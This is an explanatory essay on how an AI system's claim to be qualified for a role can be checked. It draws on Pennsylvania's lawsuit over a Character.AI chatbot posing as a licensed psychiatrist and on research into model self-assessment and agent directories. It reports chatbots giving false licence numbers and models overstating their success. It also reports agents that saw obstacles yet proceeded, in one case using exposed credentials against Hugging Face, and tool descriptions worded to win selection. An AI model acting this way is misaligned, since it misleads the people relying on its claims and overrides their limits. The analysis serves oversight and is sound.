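# How an AI system's claim to be qualified for a role can be checked

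## What it means for an AI system to claim a role

An AI system claims a role when the system, or someone acting for it, presents it as fit for an ongoing job such as renewing prescriptions, reviewing contracts, writing software or doing research. The relying party is the person, firm, authority or other AI system that decides whether to act on the claim and bears the consequences. For example, a clinic decides whether to let the system handle refills, and a patient decides whether to follow its advice. The claim is hard to judge because it usually comes from the system or its maker, and a false claim can read exactly like a true one. In May 2026, Pennsylvania filed a lawsuit over a claim of this kind.

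### The Pennsylvania case

The Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, a website and app where people talk with AI characters that other users have made. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the department alleges that an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters, then picked one named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

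The investigator told the character, Emilie, that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help. Emilie answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years, and was fully registered as a psychiatrist with the General Medical Council in the UK. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia, and gave the licence number PS306189. No valid Pennsylvania licence to practise medicine has that number. By April 17, 2026, the character had had about 45,500 interactions with users, though the number of users may be much lower.

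Pennsylvania's case rests on the Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone to practise medicine, or to attempt to offer to, without a current licence. The state argues that the company breaks this law when it lets a character that claims to be a licensed doctor talk with the public. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration wants a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case runs. The Act does not require the state to show that anyone was harmed, so the state can leave aside whether Emilie's mention of depression was good medicine. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), describes the suit as the first in which a state medical board has accused a chatbot of practising medicine without authorization. The firm adds that under many state statutes, using a protected title may by itself be a violation.

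Character Technologies would not discuss the suit, but Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports a general reply from a spokesperson. The company says that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and roleplay, and that every chat includes disclaimers to this effect, with a warning not to rely on a character for professional advice. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, a lawyers' note, explains the underlying argument that a user who knows an exchange is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

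That argument has some force. An actor who plays a surgeon does not practise surgery, even if the script has him recite a licence number. But the investigator described symptoms as his own and asked about a licence in his own state, and Emilie's answers would have suited a real consultation as well as a story. Reliance also seems to matter less here than in a patient's suit for damages, since the state can bring a case without an injured patient. Much probably depends on whether a standing disclaimer can cancel a specific false statement made later in the same chat. New York's Senate took a position on a related question when it passed bill S7263A on May 26, 2026. According to the Mondaq note, the bill would prevent chatbot operators from disclaiming liability by telling consumers that they are talking to a non-human system.

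No court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's theory yet. On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which halts most lawsuits against a company but generally not a government's regulatory enforcement. The National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* reports that the order the company proposed to the bankruptcy court does not specify whether the Pennsylvania suit may continue. In December the company named a firm called Smirks and Pangs as the buyer of the platform and its AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court set a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, and on December 3 state attorneys general who oppose the sale asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026). If the sale closes, adult users will keep their characters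 and chat histories, but a different company may be running the service that Pennsylvania wants to change.

### Four questions

Emilie's answer about the assessment ran two claims together. "Technically, I could" is about ability, and "within my remit" is about permission. Anyone who wants to check a claim to a role has to pull these apart, and then add two questions that the answer did not touch:

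- Identity: which agent is this?
- Authorization: what may it do?
- Competence: what can it do?
- Trustworthiness: will it act as it should?

An agent is an AI model and its scaffold, which together can take actions as well as answer questions. The scaffold (some papers say "harness") is everything around the model that shapes what it does: the instructions, tools, memory and control software. Emilie is a marginal case. It is a model with a written character added, and it only talked in the exchange the state describes. A system that could book the assessment or send a prescription to a pharmacy would be an agent in the full sense.

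A name is not enough to identify an AI agent, because the same name can cover different agents. A new owner of Character.AI could put another model behind Emilie and keep the name, picture and description. Identifying the agent therefore requires specifying the model, its version, the scaffold and the party responsible for them. Even with all of these details, a user knows little else about the agent. The investigator knew which character he was talking to and which company ran it, but he could not tell from that whether it held a licence.

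If Emilie had given the licence number of a real Pennsylvania psychiatrist, the state's register would have shown a valid licence belonging to somebody else. Permission therefore needs to be tied to a particular agent, which signed credentials are meant to do. Even genuine permission doesn't show that the agent is competent. Utah has agreed to a pilot in which Nolla Health issues acne prescriptions based on an AI system's scoring of photographs of the patient's face. Holland & Knight report that physicians review every prescription in the first phase. Utah gave permission first, and the pilot is meant to produce the evidence of competence.

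An AI system can be competent in a role without being licensed for it or truthful about its credentials. Raising depression with a man who reports sadness, emptiness and constant fatigue is sensible, though one sensible remark is weak evidence of skill. Even if Emilie could have passed every examination in psychiatry, it would still have had no licence in Pennsylvania (whether a machine could hold one is a separate question), and it would still have given a false licence number to a person who had just described symptoms of illness.

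An agent that behaves impeccably may still be bad at the job. It might disclose that it is an AI, keep within its permissions and pass difficult cases to a physician, yet miss a dangerous combination of drugs because its training did not cover it. An agent may also behave well only until a user instructs it differently. According to Insurance Journal (2026), reporters at Spotlight PA, a Pennsylvania news organisation, asked a chatbot on the companion app Replika whether it was a doctor. It said that it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the testers told it that it was a doctor, it gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. A relying party who had stopped after the first exchange would have judged its conduct to be good.

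The four questions also call for different kinds of evidence. Identity and authorization are largely matters of record, which a relying party can look up if somebody keeps the record. Emilie's licence number was therefore the easy part of the claim to check. Competence and trustworthiness are predictions about how the agent will perform on future cases, so a relying party cannot look them up in a register.

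### Who is making the claim

For a relying party, a qualification is the abilities and conduct that a role requires. The word also commonly means a document certifying that a candidate has them, and a candidate may have either without the other. Claims that an AI system is qualified come from the model itself, its developer or seller, or a directory listing that any of them may have written.

A language model generates statements about itself the same way it generates all its text, by continuing the conversation with words that are likely to come next. When someone in the conversation has just asked a psychiatrist for a licence number, a number is a likely continuation. This is probably all that happened with Emilie. It differs from overconfidence, where a system misjudges what it can do, because a licence is recorded on a register and a system could not learn whether it holds one by knowing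 itself better.

*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, June 2026) reports that chatbots on five websites claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences when Spotlight PA prompted them. The reporters were looking for such answers and had to push Replika's chatbot to give one. Their test therefore shows that the false claim is easy to obtain, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

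Developers and sellers usually back their product's claims, since they gain when people adopt it. Character Technologies did the opposite. It told users in disclaimers not to rely on its characters, while one character told a user that it was a licensed doctor. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system has two contradictory statements about it and needs a reason to prefer one. The developer's statement has an advantage over the model's because a court can hold a company to what it says. Pennsylvania's suit in effect tries to make the company answer for what the model says as well. How much this helps depends on whether the company still exists and is solvent when something goes wrong.

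A directory listing looks more independent than it is, because a platform displays it in the same format as all the others. The user who made the Emilie character, acting here in the developer's place, presumably wrote its description. The description may well have shaped the model's answers too, since users of Character.AI give their characters a personality. If so, the listing and the character's account of itself both come from one sentence by one person, and their agreement adds no evidence. The figures beside a listing don't help much either, because they measure popularity. According to the Insurance Journal account, "Dr. Jenna", a character on another app, Talkie, had more than 37,000 "connectors" and more than 1,300 followers. When asked for its credentials, it said that it had been practising medicine for five years. If the relying party is itself an agent that picks a helper from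 a directory, it may read only the listing and its figures.

### A role is more than a task

A role is an ongoing set of tasks, together with the permissions and duties that go with them. Answering "Could these symptoms be depression?" is a single task with a beginning and an end, and an expert can mark the answer. When Emilie spoke of its remit as a doctor, it claimed a whole role, which is much larger than any one such task.

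An AI system in a role works over a long period, so small error rates add up. An agent that handles 99% of prescription renewals correctly would look excellent on a test of fifty, but over 1,000 renewals it will make about ten mistakes on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it makes none is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. The patients also change, new drugs come onto the market and the developer updates the model, so the agent working in the second year may not be the one tested at the start.

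A role also includes cases that nobody listed beforehand. A patient asking for a refill may mention in passing that she is pregnant or has thought about ending her life. A system that only processes the refill has completed the task but failed in the role. A record of completed tasks, however long, covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. The relying party also wants to know how the agent will handle situations outside that record, including whether it will recognize them.

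A role also carries permissions to read records, write to a pharmacy, spend money or sign documents. A wrong answer about a dose does damage only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent that can issue prescriptions can act on its own mistake. Holland & Knight draw a practical line in roughly the same place. On one side are tools for scheduling, neutral education or support to clinicians. On the other are tools that ask about symptoms, interpret the answers and deliver a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for a particular patient. On that view, a tool with clinical functions has a clinical role even if its job title is modest.

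Before granting a role, a relying party must know which model and scaffold it is getting and who will tell it when either changes. It must know which tasks, data and actions the role covers, and whether it has the authority to hand them over. It needs evidence of how the agent performs on cases like those the role will bring, including unlisted ones, and of how the agent behaves when a user's instructions push it beyond the role's limits. It must also know who produced each piece of evidence and what that party stands to gain. If it lacks some of this, it can still grant something narrower, such as drafting renewals that a physician checks and signs.

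## What AI systems say about their own abilities

Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system can start by asking it whether it can do a task or fill a role. The system's own estimate is called a self-assessment. Unlike a licence, the ability to repair a particular fault in a program depends on the system itself, so an outsider might learn something new from its estimate. Researchers have tested such estimates mostly on programming tasks, where automatic tests show whether an attempt succeeded, and in settings where the system gained nothing by deliberately overstating its ability.

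### Calibration and discrimination

A system's estimates of its own chances of success can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the system succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance. Discrimination means that the system gives higher probabilities to tasks it will succeed at than to tasks it will fail.

Suppose that three systems each attempt ten tasks and succeed on five. They estimate their chances in advance as follows.

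| System | Stated probabilities | Average estimate | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten tasks | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 95% for the five successes, 85% for the five failures | 90% | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| C | 80% for five tasks, of which four succeed; 20% for the other five, of which one succeeds | 50% | 0.8 | 0.16 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between successes and failures. System B discriminates perfectly, giving every success a higher estimate than every failure, but it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. System C is calibrated and discriminates fairly well.

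AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. System C's five successes and five failures form 25 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 16 of them, the two are equal in eight, and the failure has the higher estimate in one, so the AUROC is $(16 + 4)/25 = 0.8$.

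The Brier score reflects calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. System B scores worse than System A, which gives 50% every time, because each of System B's failures adds $0.85^2 = 0.7225$ to the sum.

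System B is still the more useful of the two, because anyone who has compared its estimates with its results can choose to accept only the tasks it rates above 90%. System A's estimates don't allow this kind of selection. In general, an outsider can use a record of results to correct poor calibration, but not to add discrimination that the estimates lack.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on how language models monitor themselves, describes the findings on calibration as mixed and dependent on the task. Overconfidence is common, but one study found models underconfident. Some models have distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better than people did, for example when predicting American football results, though those experiments tended to use fewer than 50 examples.

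### Estimates before and during the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports one of the larger tests of how well models predict their own success before attempting a task. The researchers used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told each model not to solve the problem, warned it that a later failure would be very costly, and asked for its chance of success in a single attempt. The model then tried the task in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task there first and report a result instead of a prediction.

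Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, which means their estimates predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models did not tend to assess themselves more accurately. More capable Claude models tended to be better calibrated and better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, although most Claude models still made this distinction less well than several Llama and GPT models. A developer's newer, more capable model therefore does not necessarily assess itself more accurately.

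Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one, and a model that declined earned nothing. Earlier offers, attempts and results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. To build the sequences, they took 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed, and arranged the two kinds in each of the 512 possible orders, so half of the contracts overall were solvable. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or declining every contract, and $0.50 per contract by accepting only the solvable ones.

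No model fully adjusted its estimates to its record, and at the ninth contract their average estimates were all still above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, though its AUROC had not improved. A system that accepts every contract makes no use of whatever ability it has to tell likely successes from likely failures. It starts to benefit from that ability when it declines the tasks it rates lowest. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptances, and its profit stayed near zero.

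A system that loses money on such contracts may be misjudging its chances of success or choosing badly given its estimates. If a contract pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, a system that puts its chance of success at $p$ expects to earn $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ dollars, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 50%. A system that states 80% expects to earn $0.60. If its true chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average, but accepting was still sensible given its estimate.

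The researchers found this pattern in all the models. For each level of earnings so far, they looked for the cut-off in a model's estimates that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and most decisions were consistent with it. They also used the cut-offs to work out how much each model valued an extra dollar. All the models preferred more money to less and were somewhat averse to risk, as people usually are. The models therefore decided sensibly given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. I would expect some of this consistency anyway, since each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same short line of text. Still, the result is fairly encouraging for a relying party, who can use a record of results to correct inflated estimates but would not get much help from one if the system chose erratically.

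The researchers expected AI systems to estimate their chance of success more accurately as they worked on a task and gained information, but only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models tested, became substantially less overconfident. The test used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in published software, which an agent repairs by reading files, running commands and editing code. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 of these tool calls per task, and they estimated their chance of eventual success after each one. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the estimates distinguished the two better at first, but later did so less well than at the start. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than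 the others.

### Reviewing finished work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of an AI agent's chance of success made before it began a coding task with estimates made after seeing the finished repair. The study used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult benchmark whose repairs run to about 107 lines of code across four files. The estimates came from a reviewer built on the same model as the working agent, which was GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also repeated the review of finished repairs, this time telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

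| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after the work | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100 tasks. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

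The evidence on discrimination is much weaker. Before the work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. After the work, it was 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. The drop in all three models suggests that seeing the repair may have made the reviewers slightly worse at telling successes from failures. But each model had only 22 to 35 successes, and the 95% confidence intervals are too wide to establish a drop for any one model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For most of these reviewers, the results are also consistent with chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

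If the drop is real, a likely cause is that a finished repair looks plausible. In one task, a failed repair added a single line so that a library catalogue would fetch an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer found the line reasonable and put the chance that the repair worked at 85%. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data further, noticed that the output code would still leave the identifier out, and put the chance at 25%.

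Looking for bugs lowered all three models' estimates, but not necessarily because they found real faults. A reviewer that takes about 12 points off every estimate becomes better calibrated on hard tasks but no better at telling successful repairs from failed ones. GPT-5.2-Codex came close to this, dropping 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped eight points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini 3 Pro dropped five and 18, so their reviews may have found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant with 100 tasks. The extra scrutiny also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

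An outsider could have corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates more easily. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual results. They measured the remaining error by grouping similar estimates and averaging the gap between stated and actual success in each group. The error was 0.42 with ordinary review, 0.30 with a review that looked for bugs, and 0.01 after Platt scaling. However, the corrected estimates still separate successes from failures poorly (AUROC 0.58), so a relying party can learn little from them beyond the agent's overall success rate of about a third.

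Agreement between models does not make their predictions reliable. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. They agreed because they were all overconfident. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

Reviewers that watched the work in progress usually became less confident as it went on, by about the same amount whether the attempt was heading for success or failure. Three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 put the average chance of success at 17%, when the true figure was 27%. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident instead, but they were judging their own work, and the models and prompts also differed between the studies. Anyone relying on such estimates therefore can't assume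 they will be too high or too low without testing their own set-up.

### Bidding for work

A relying party might let agents compete for a task, with each agent naming a price that reflects its chance of success. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether models' self-assessments are good enough for this. They asked six models for the probability of completing each of 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software faults. They calculated a bid from each estimate and randomly drew a price of up to $1 as the most the buyer would pay. A model won the task if its bid was no higher than that price.

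| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

The three GPT models were clearly underconfident. One reason may be that they were tested in a different setup from the one they were asked about. The prompt described the task and asked about "one attempt", but the results came from runs in a strong scaffold that let the model run tests and revise its work. The models could hardly predict how much the scaffold would help, because it had not been described to them.

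The tasks were also easier than those in SWE-bench Pro, and the models' estimates of their success changed much less than their success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used and on 81% of the easier tasks, but its average estimate before the work rose only from 64% to 77%. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 22% to 81%, while its estimate fell from 99% to 93%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and scaffolds differed, but it suggests that whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident depends a good deal on how hard the tasks are.

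The bids show what such errors cost. Suppose that an attempt costs an agent $c$, that a failure brings a penalty $k$, and that the buyer pays $b$ only for a success. An agent with probability of success $p$ breaks even when its expected income $pb$ equals its cost plus the expected penalty, so its break-even bid is

$$b^* = \frac{c + k(1-p)}{p}$$

If a task costs $0.10 to attempt, failure carries a $2 penalty and the true success rate is 80%, the break-even bid is $(0.10 + 0.40)/0.80$, or about $0.63. A system that estimates its chance of success at 93% bids $(0.10 + 0.14)/0.93$, or about $0.26. If the buyer pays that amount, the system loses about $0.29 per task on average. A system that estimates its chance at 63% bids about $1.33 and gets no work from a buyer who will pay at most $1, even if it would succeed 80% of the time.

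An auction therefore tends to give work to the agent that overrates itself most. In the simulation, Gemini 3 Pro won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 only 5.4%, though they succeeded equally often. These win rates are probably more reliable than the paper's profit figures. Gemini 3 Pro earned the most, $0.303 per task, which is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty for failures when it failed on about one task in five.

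Fradkin and Krishnan also tried telling each model, before each task, its pass rate on the other tasks, its average stated confidence and how much it usually underestimated its use of computing. The mean Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169, and calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. Average auction profit barely changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model can use its overall pass rate to correct estimates that are generally too high or too low, but not to predict which tasks it will fail.

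### Recognizing a limit and acting on it

An accurate estimate of a system's own abilities doesn't protect anyone if the system attempts the task regardless. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) separated recognizing a problem from acting on it by altering ordinary computer tasks so that nobody could properly complete them. In one, a user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent was supposed to report the problem and stop, and it had an official way to do so.

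In 64 tasks that each contained an obstacle, an agent running GPT-5.5 recognized the obstacle in 54 (84.4%) but handled only 26 correctly (40.6%). The gap of 28 tasks includes more than cases where the agent saw the problem and continued anyway. To count as correct, the agent also had to avoid inventing a result, file the formal notice itself and give the right reason, so some of the shortfall may be procedural. The share handled correctly also varied between runs, reaching 45.3% and 53.1% in two later starting runs on the same tasks.

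A similar case occurred outside a benchmark in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's investigation, cited by Chen and colleagues, one agent acknowledged that a proposed use of exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

An automated search for a better scaffold, the instructions and control software around a model, raised the share of correctly handled tasks from 45.3% to 93.8% without altering the model, but these were the same tasks that had guided the search. In a retail setting, a scaffold tuned only to stop at obstacles handled 8 of 32 new blocked tasks correctly, the same number as before tuning. It also completed only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. A relying party that rewards only caution may therefore get a much less useful agent that is no better at recognizing blocked tasks.

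*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks. One task in each pair contained a reason to refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a failed tool. An agent got credit for a pair only if it held back on that task and acted on the other, so always acting and always refusing both scored zero. The test covered 263 pairs and 17 models, including GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1% of those that did not.

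A model that completed the feasible version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back in the infeasible version. The models were not noticeably more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to produce a report. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent saw it and went ahead anyway. Language models produced the tasks and did much of the marking, although human annotators judged 94% to 98% of a sample of task pairs to be well designed.

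An AI system can use outside tools more or less often than it says it needs to. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that included 398 needing no outside tool, such as translation and summarizing. When the researchers asked in advance, GPT-5.5 answered that it needed no tool on 68% of these tasks, but it worked without one on only 33%. GPT-4o answered that it needed no tool on 24% and worked without one on 46%.

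A relying party could take the decision about whether to attempt a task away from the model. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) compared this with gentler measures on 16 models. Most were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model. Wang measured how often a model went ahead and answered wrongly in subjects where earlier tests had shown it to be weak. The rate was 60.0% with no help and 60.5% when the model saw its own scores. It fell to 51.4% when the model was also told to act on the scores, and to 14.3% when a separate program passed tasks in weak subjects to someone else.

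That last figure overstates the method's benefit, because a task that the program hands over never counts as a failure by the model, even if the helper then gets it wrong. About 39% of the handovers were also unnecessary. When Wang allowed for helpers who were right only half the time, the method raised overall success from 37.3% to 47.5%, a smaller but more meaningful gain. The study is by one independent researcher, and its text and tables disagree on some failure rates, so it deserves less weight than the others. Its result on showing models their scores is still compatible with MarketBench, where showing a model its record improved its stated probabilities but had little effect on the outcome.

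### What a self-assessment is good for

The most defensible use of an agent's confidence estimates is to rank tasks. If an agent drafts prescription renewals and a physician has time to check only some of them closely, the physician can start with the drafts that the agent rates lowest. This requires discrimination but not calibration, so it works even if every estimate is 30 points too high. The benefit may be small. At an AUROC of 0.64, the agent would rate a sound draft above a faulty one only 64% of the time, and it would rate many faulty drafts highly.

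An agent's low estimate of its chance of success can also trigger a handover to a person. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, few successful attempts had estimates below 30%, so a rule that stopped those tasks would have interrupted little good work. The absence of a low estimate is much weaker evidence that the work is good, because many failed attempts had estimates of 70% or more. The clinic should therefore keep checking a random sample of the drafts that the agent rates highly. It should also put the handover rule in software outside the model, because an agent may recognize a problem and carry on anyway.

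The relying party has to base the cut-off for such a rule on the system's results rather than take its estimates at face value. In the invented example, a cut-off of 90% would work perfectly for System B, but one of 80% would be useless. The right cut-off may change with the model, the scaffold and the difficulty of the work, so the relying party needs to check it again when any of these changes. The newest models in the studies were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have released newer ones since.

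Self-assessment is least useful for deciding whether to grant a role. These studies covered single tasks, usually with a test that determined whether the answer was correct, whereas a role includes cases that nobody has listed. To use an agent's estimates, a clinic would first need a record of renewals with known outcomes. That record would show how often the agent gets renewals right, which is better evidence than the agent's self-assessment.

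## Claims by a candidate that gains from the role

The systems in those studies often misjudged themselves, but they had nothing to gain by overstating their ability on purpose. A company that sells a prescription agent does gain if a clinic overrates the agent. So the clinic has to ask whether the company is mistaken and whether it would have made the same claim about a bad agent.

### Mistakes and interested claims

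An honest mistake is a false claim that fits the evidence the claimant had. An interested claim is one made for gain, whether or not the evidence supports it. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know what the claimant knew. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, made this visible in a simulated market for real tools that fetch data from Amazon and Instagram. AI agents acted as sellers and wrote the tools' descriptions, and each seller saw one real output from its own tool. If that output included a product's bestseller rank, a seller that advertised bestseller ranks was being honest, even if the tool usually left them out. If the output had no rank, the seller's own evidence did not support the claim.

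The party that gains from a claim may be the seller, who earns money when somebody adopts the agent, or the operator, the firm that deploys the agent and saves money as long as others accept the agent's work. It may also be the system itself, if it has aims such as wider access or continued operation. In Tang and colleagues' market, the vendors stood to gain. The models were instructed to get their tools selected more often, and the results can be explained without assuming that the models wanted anything for themselves.

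A remedy has to reach the party whose interest is behind the claim. A fine gives a seller a reason to check its listing or use a more careful model, but it restrains a system with its own aims only if it affects those aims.

### Why a free claim carries little information

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot check. The standard analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Applied to a directory of AI agents, the argument needs three premises:

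1. Any agent can make any claim at no cost, whether the claim is true or false.
2. The relying party cannot check the claim before choosing.
3. Every agent gains if the relying party thinks it reliable, whatever its real ability.

Suppose the words "highly accurate" made buyers more likely to choose an agent. Poor agents would gain from using them too, and nothing would stop them. Once every listing contained the words, buyers would learn nothing from them. The same is true of any other wording, however detailed.

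The third premise is the most open to challenge. Crawford and Sobel showed that even a claim anyone could make can convey some information when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. An agent that earns nothing for failed work, for example, has some reason to turn down tasks it cannot do. A claim against the speaker's interest is also more believable. An agent that admits it cannot handle children's doses gives up business, so a clinic has reason to take the admission seriously.

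### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, so buyers offer one price based on average quality. Sellers of better goods leave if they need more than that price. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and sellers of the next-best goods may leave too.

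Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to a buyer and a failed one is worth nothing. Half the agents are reliable and half are poor.

| Agent | Success rate | Expected value to the buyer | Cost of doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 95% | 9.50 | 8 |
| Poor | 60% | 6.00 | 4 |

A buyer who could identify a reliable agent would pay it 9. A buyer who cannot tell reliable agents from poor ones expects an average value of $(9.50 + 6.00)/2 = 7.75$, so will pay no more than that. Reliable agents would lose at least 0.25 per task at that price, so they leave. Buyers then pay at most 6, which still covers a poor agent's costs. Reliable agents would stay only if they made up at least four sevenths of the supply, or about 57%.

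The loss in this example is modest because even a poor agent's work is worth 2 more than it costs. But a failed prescription renewal does harm beyond the wasted fee. If each failure costs the buyer a further 5, a poor agent's work is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 5 = 4$, exactly what it costs. The reliable agents still leave, and nobody gains from the agents that remain.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies this argument to directories in which AI agents find and hire one another. The single-author paper is conceptual, with proofs and a simulation but no measurements of a real directory. Mittal points out that listings under the two main protocols, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, describe a skill and how to call it but have no field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports the claim or when the evidence expires. *Knowledge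 Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) describes a common arrangement for using such listings, in which a controlling program, typically a language model, compares the task with each agent's description of itself and picks the best match. Vague or overlapping descriptions can send work to the wrong agent even if everyone is honest.

Mittal also shows that quality can collapse even if nobody leaves the market. A provider can pay to make its agent reliable, but buyers see only the listing, so the price would stay the same and the provider has no reason to pay. In the simulation, agents succeed 55% or 92% of the time, and half of the providers invest in reliability at the start. Within a few rounds, almost none do. Mittal chose the success rates and the rules, so the simulation illustrates the proof but does not test it. Failures also compound when agents hire other agents. If three agents in a row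 each succeed 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain succeeds only about 61% of the time.

### Experiments on descriptions

The theory assumes that buyers respond to descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested this by giving language models two tools that did the same thing and changing only one description. They used 258 questions and presented the tools in both orders, because models tend to favour the first. When they added a sentence that called one tool the most effective for the purpose and urged its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of tests and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Combining several edits produced more than 11 times the usage of the original. GPT-4.1 also used a tool nearly five times as often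 when the only addition to its description was that the tool was maintained.

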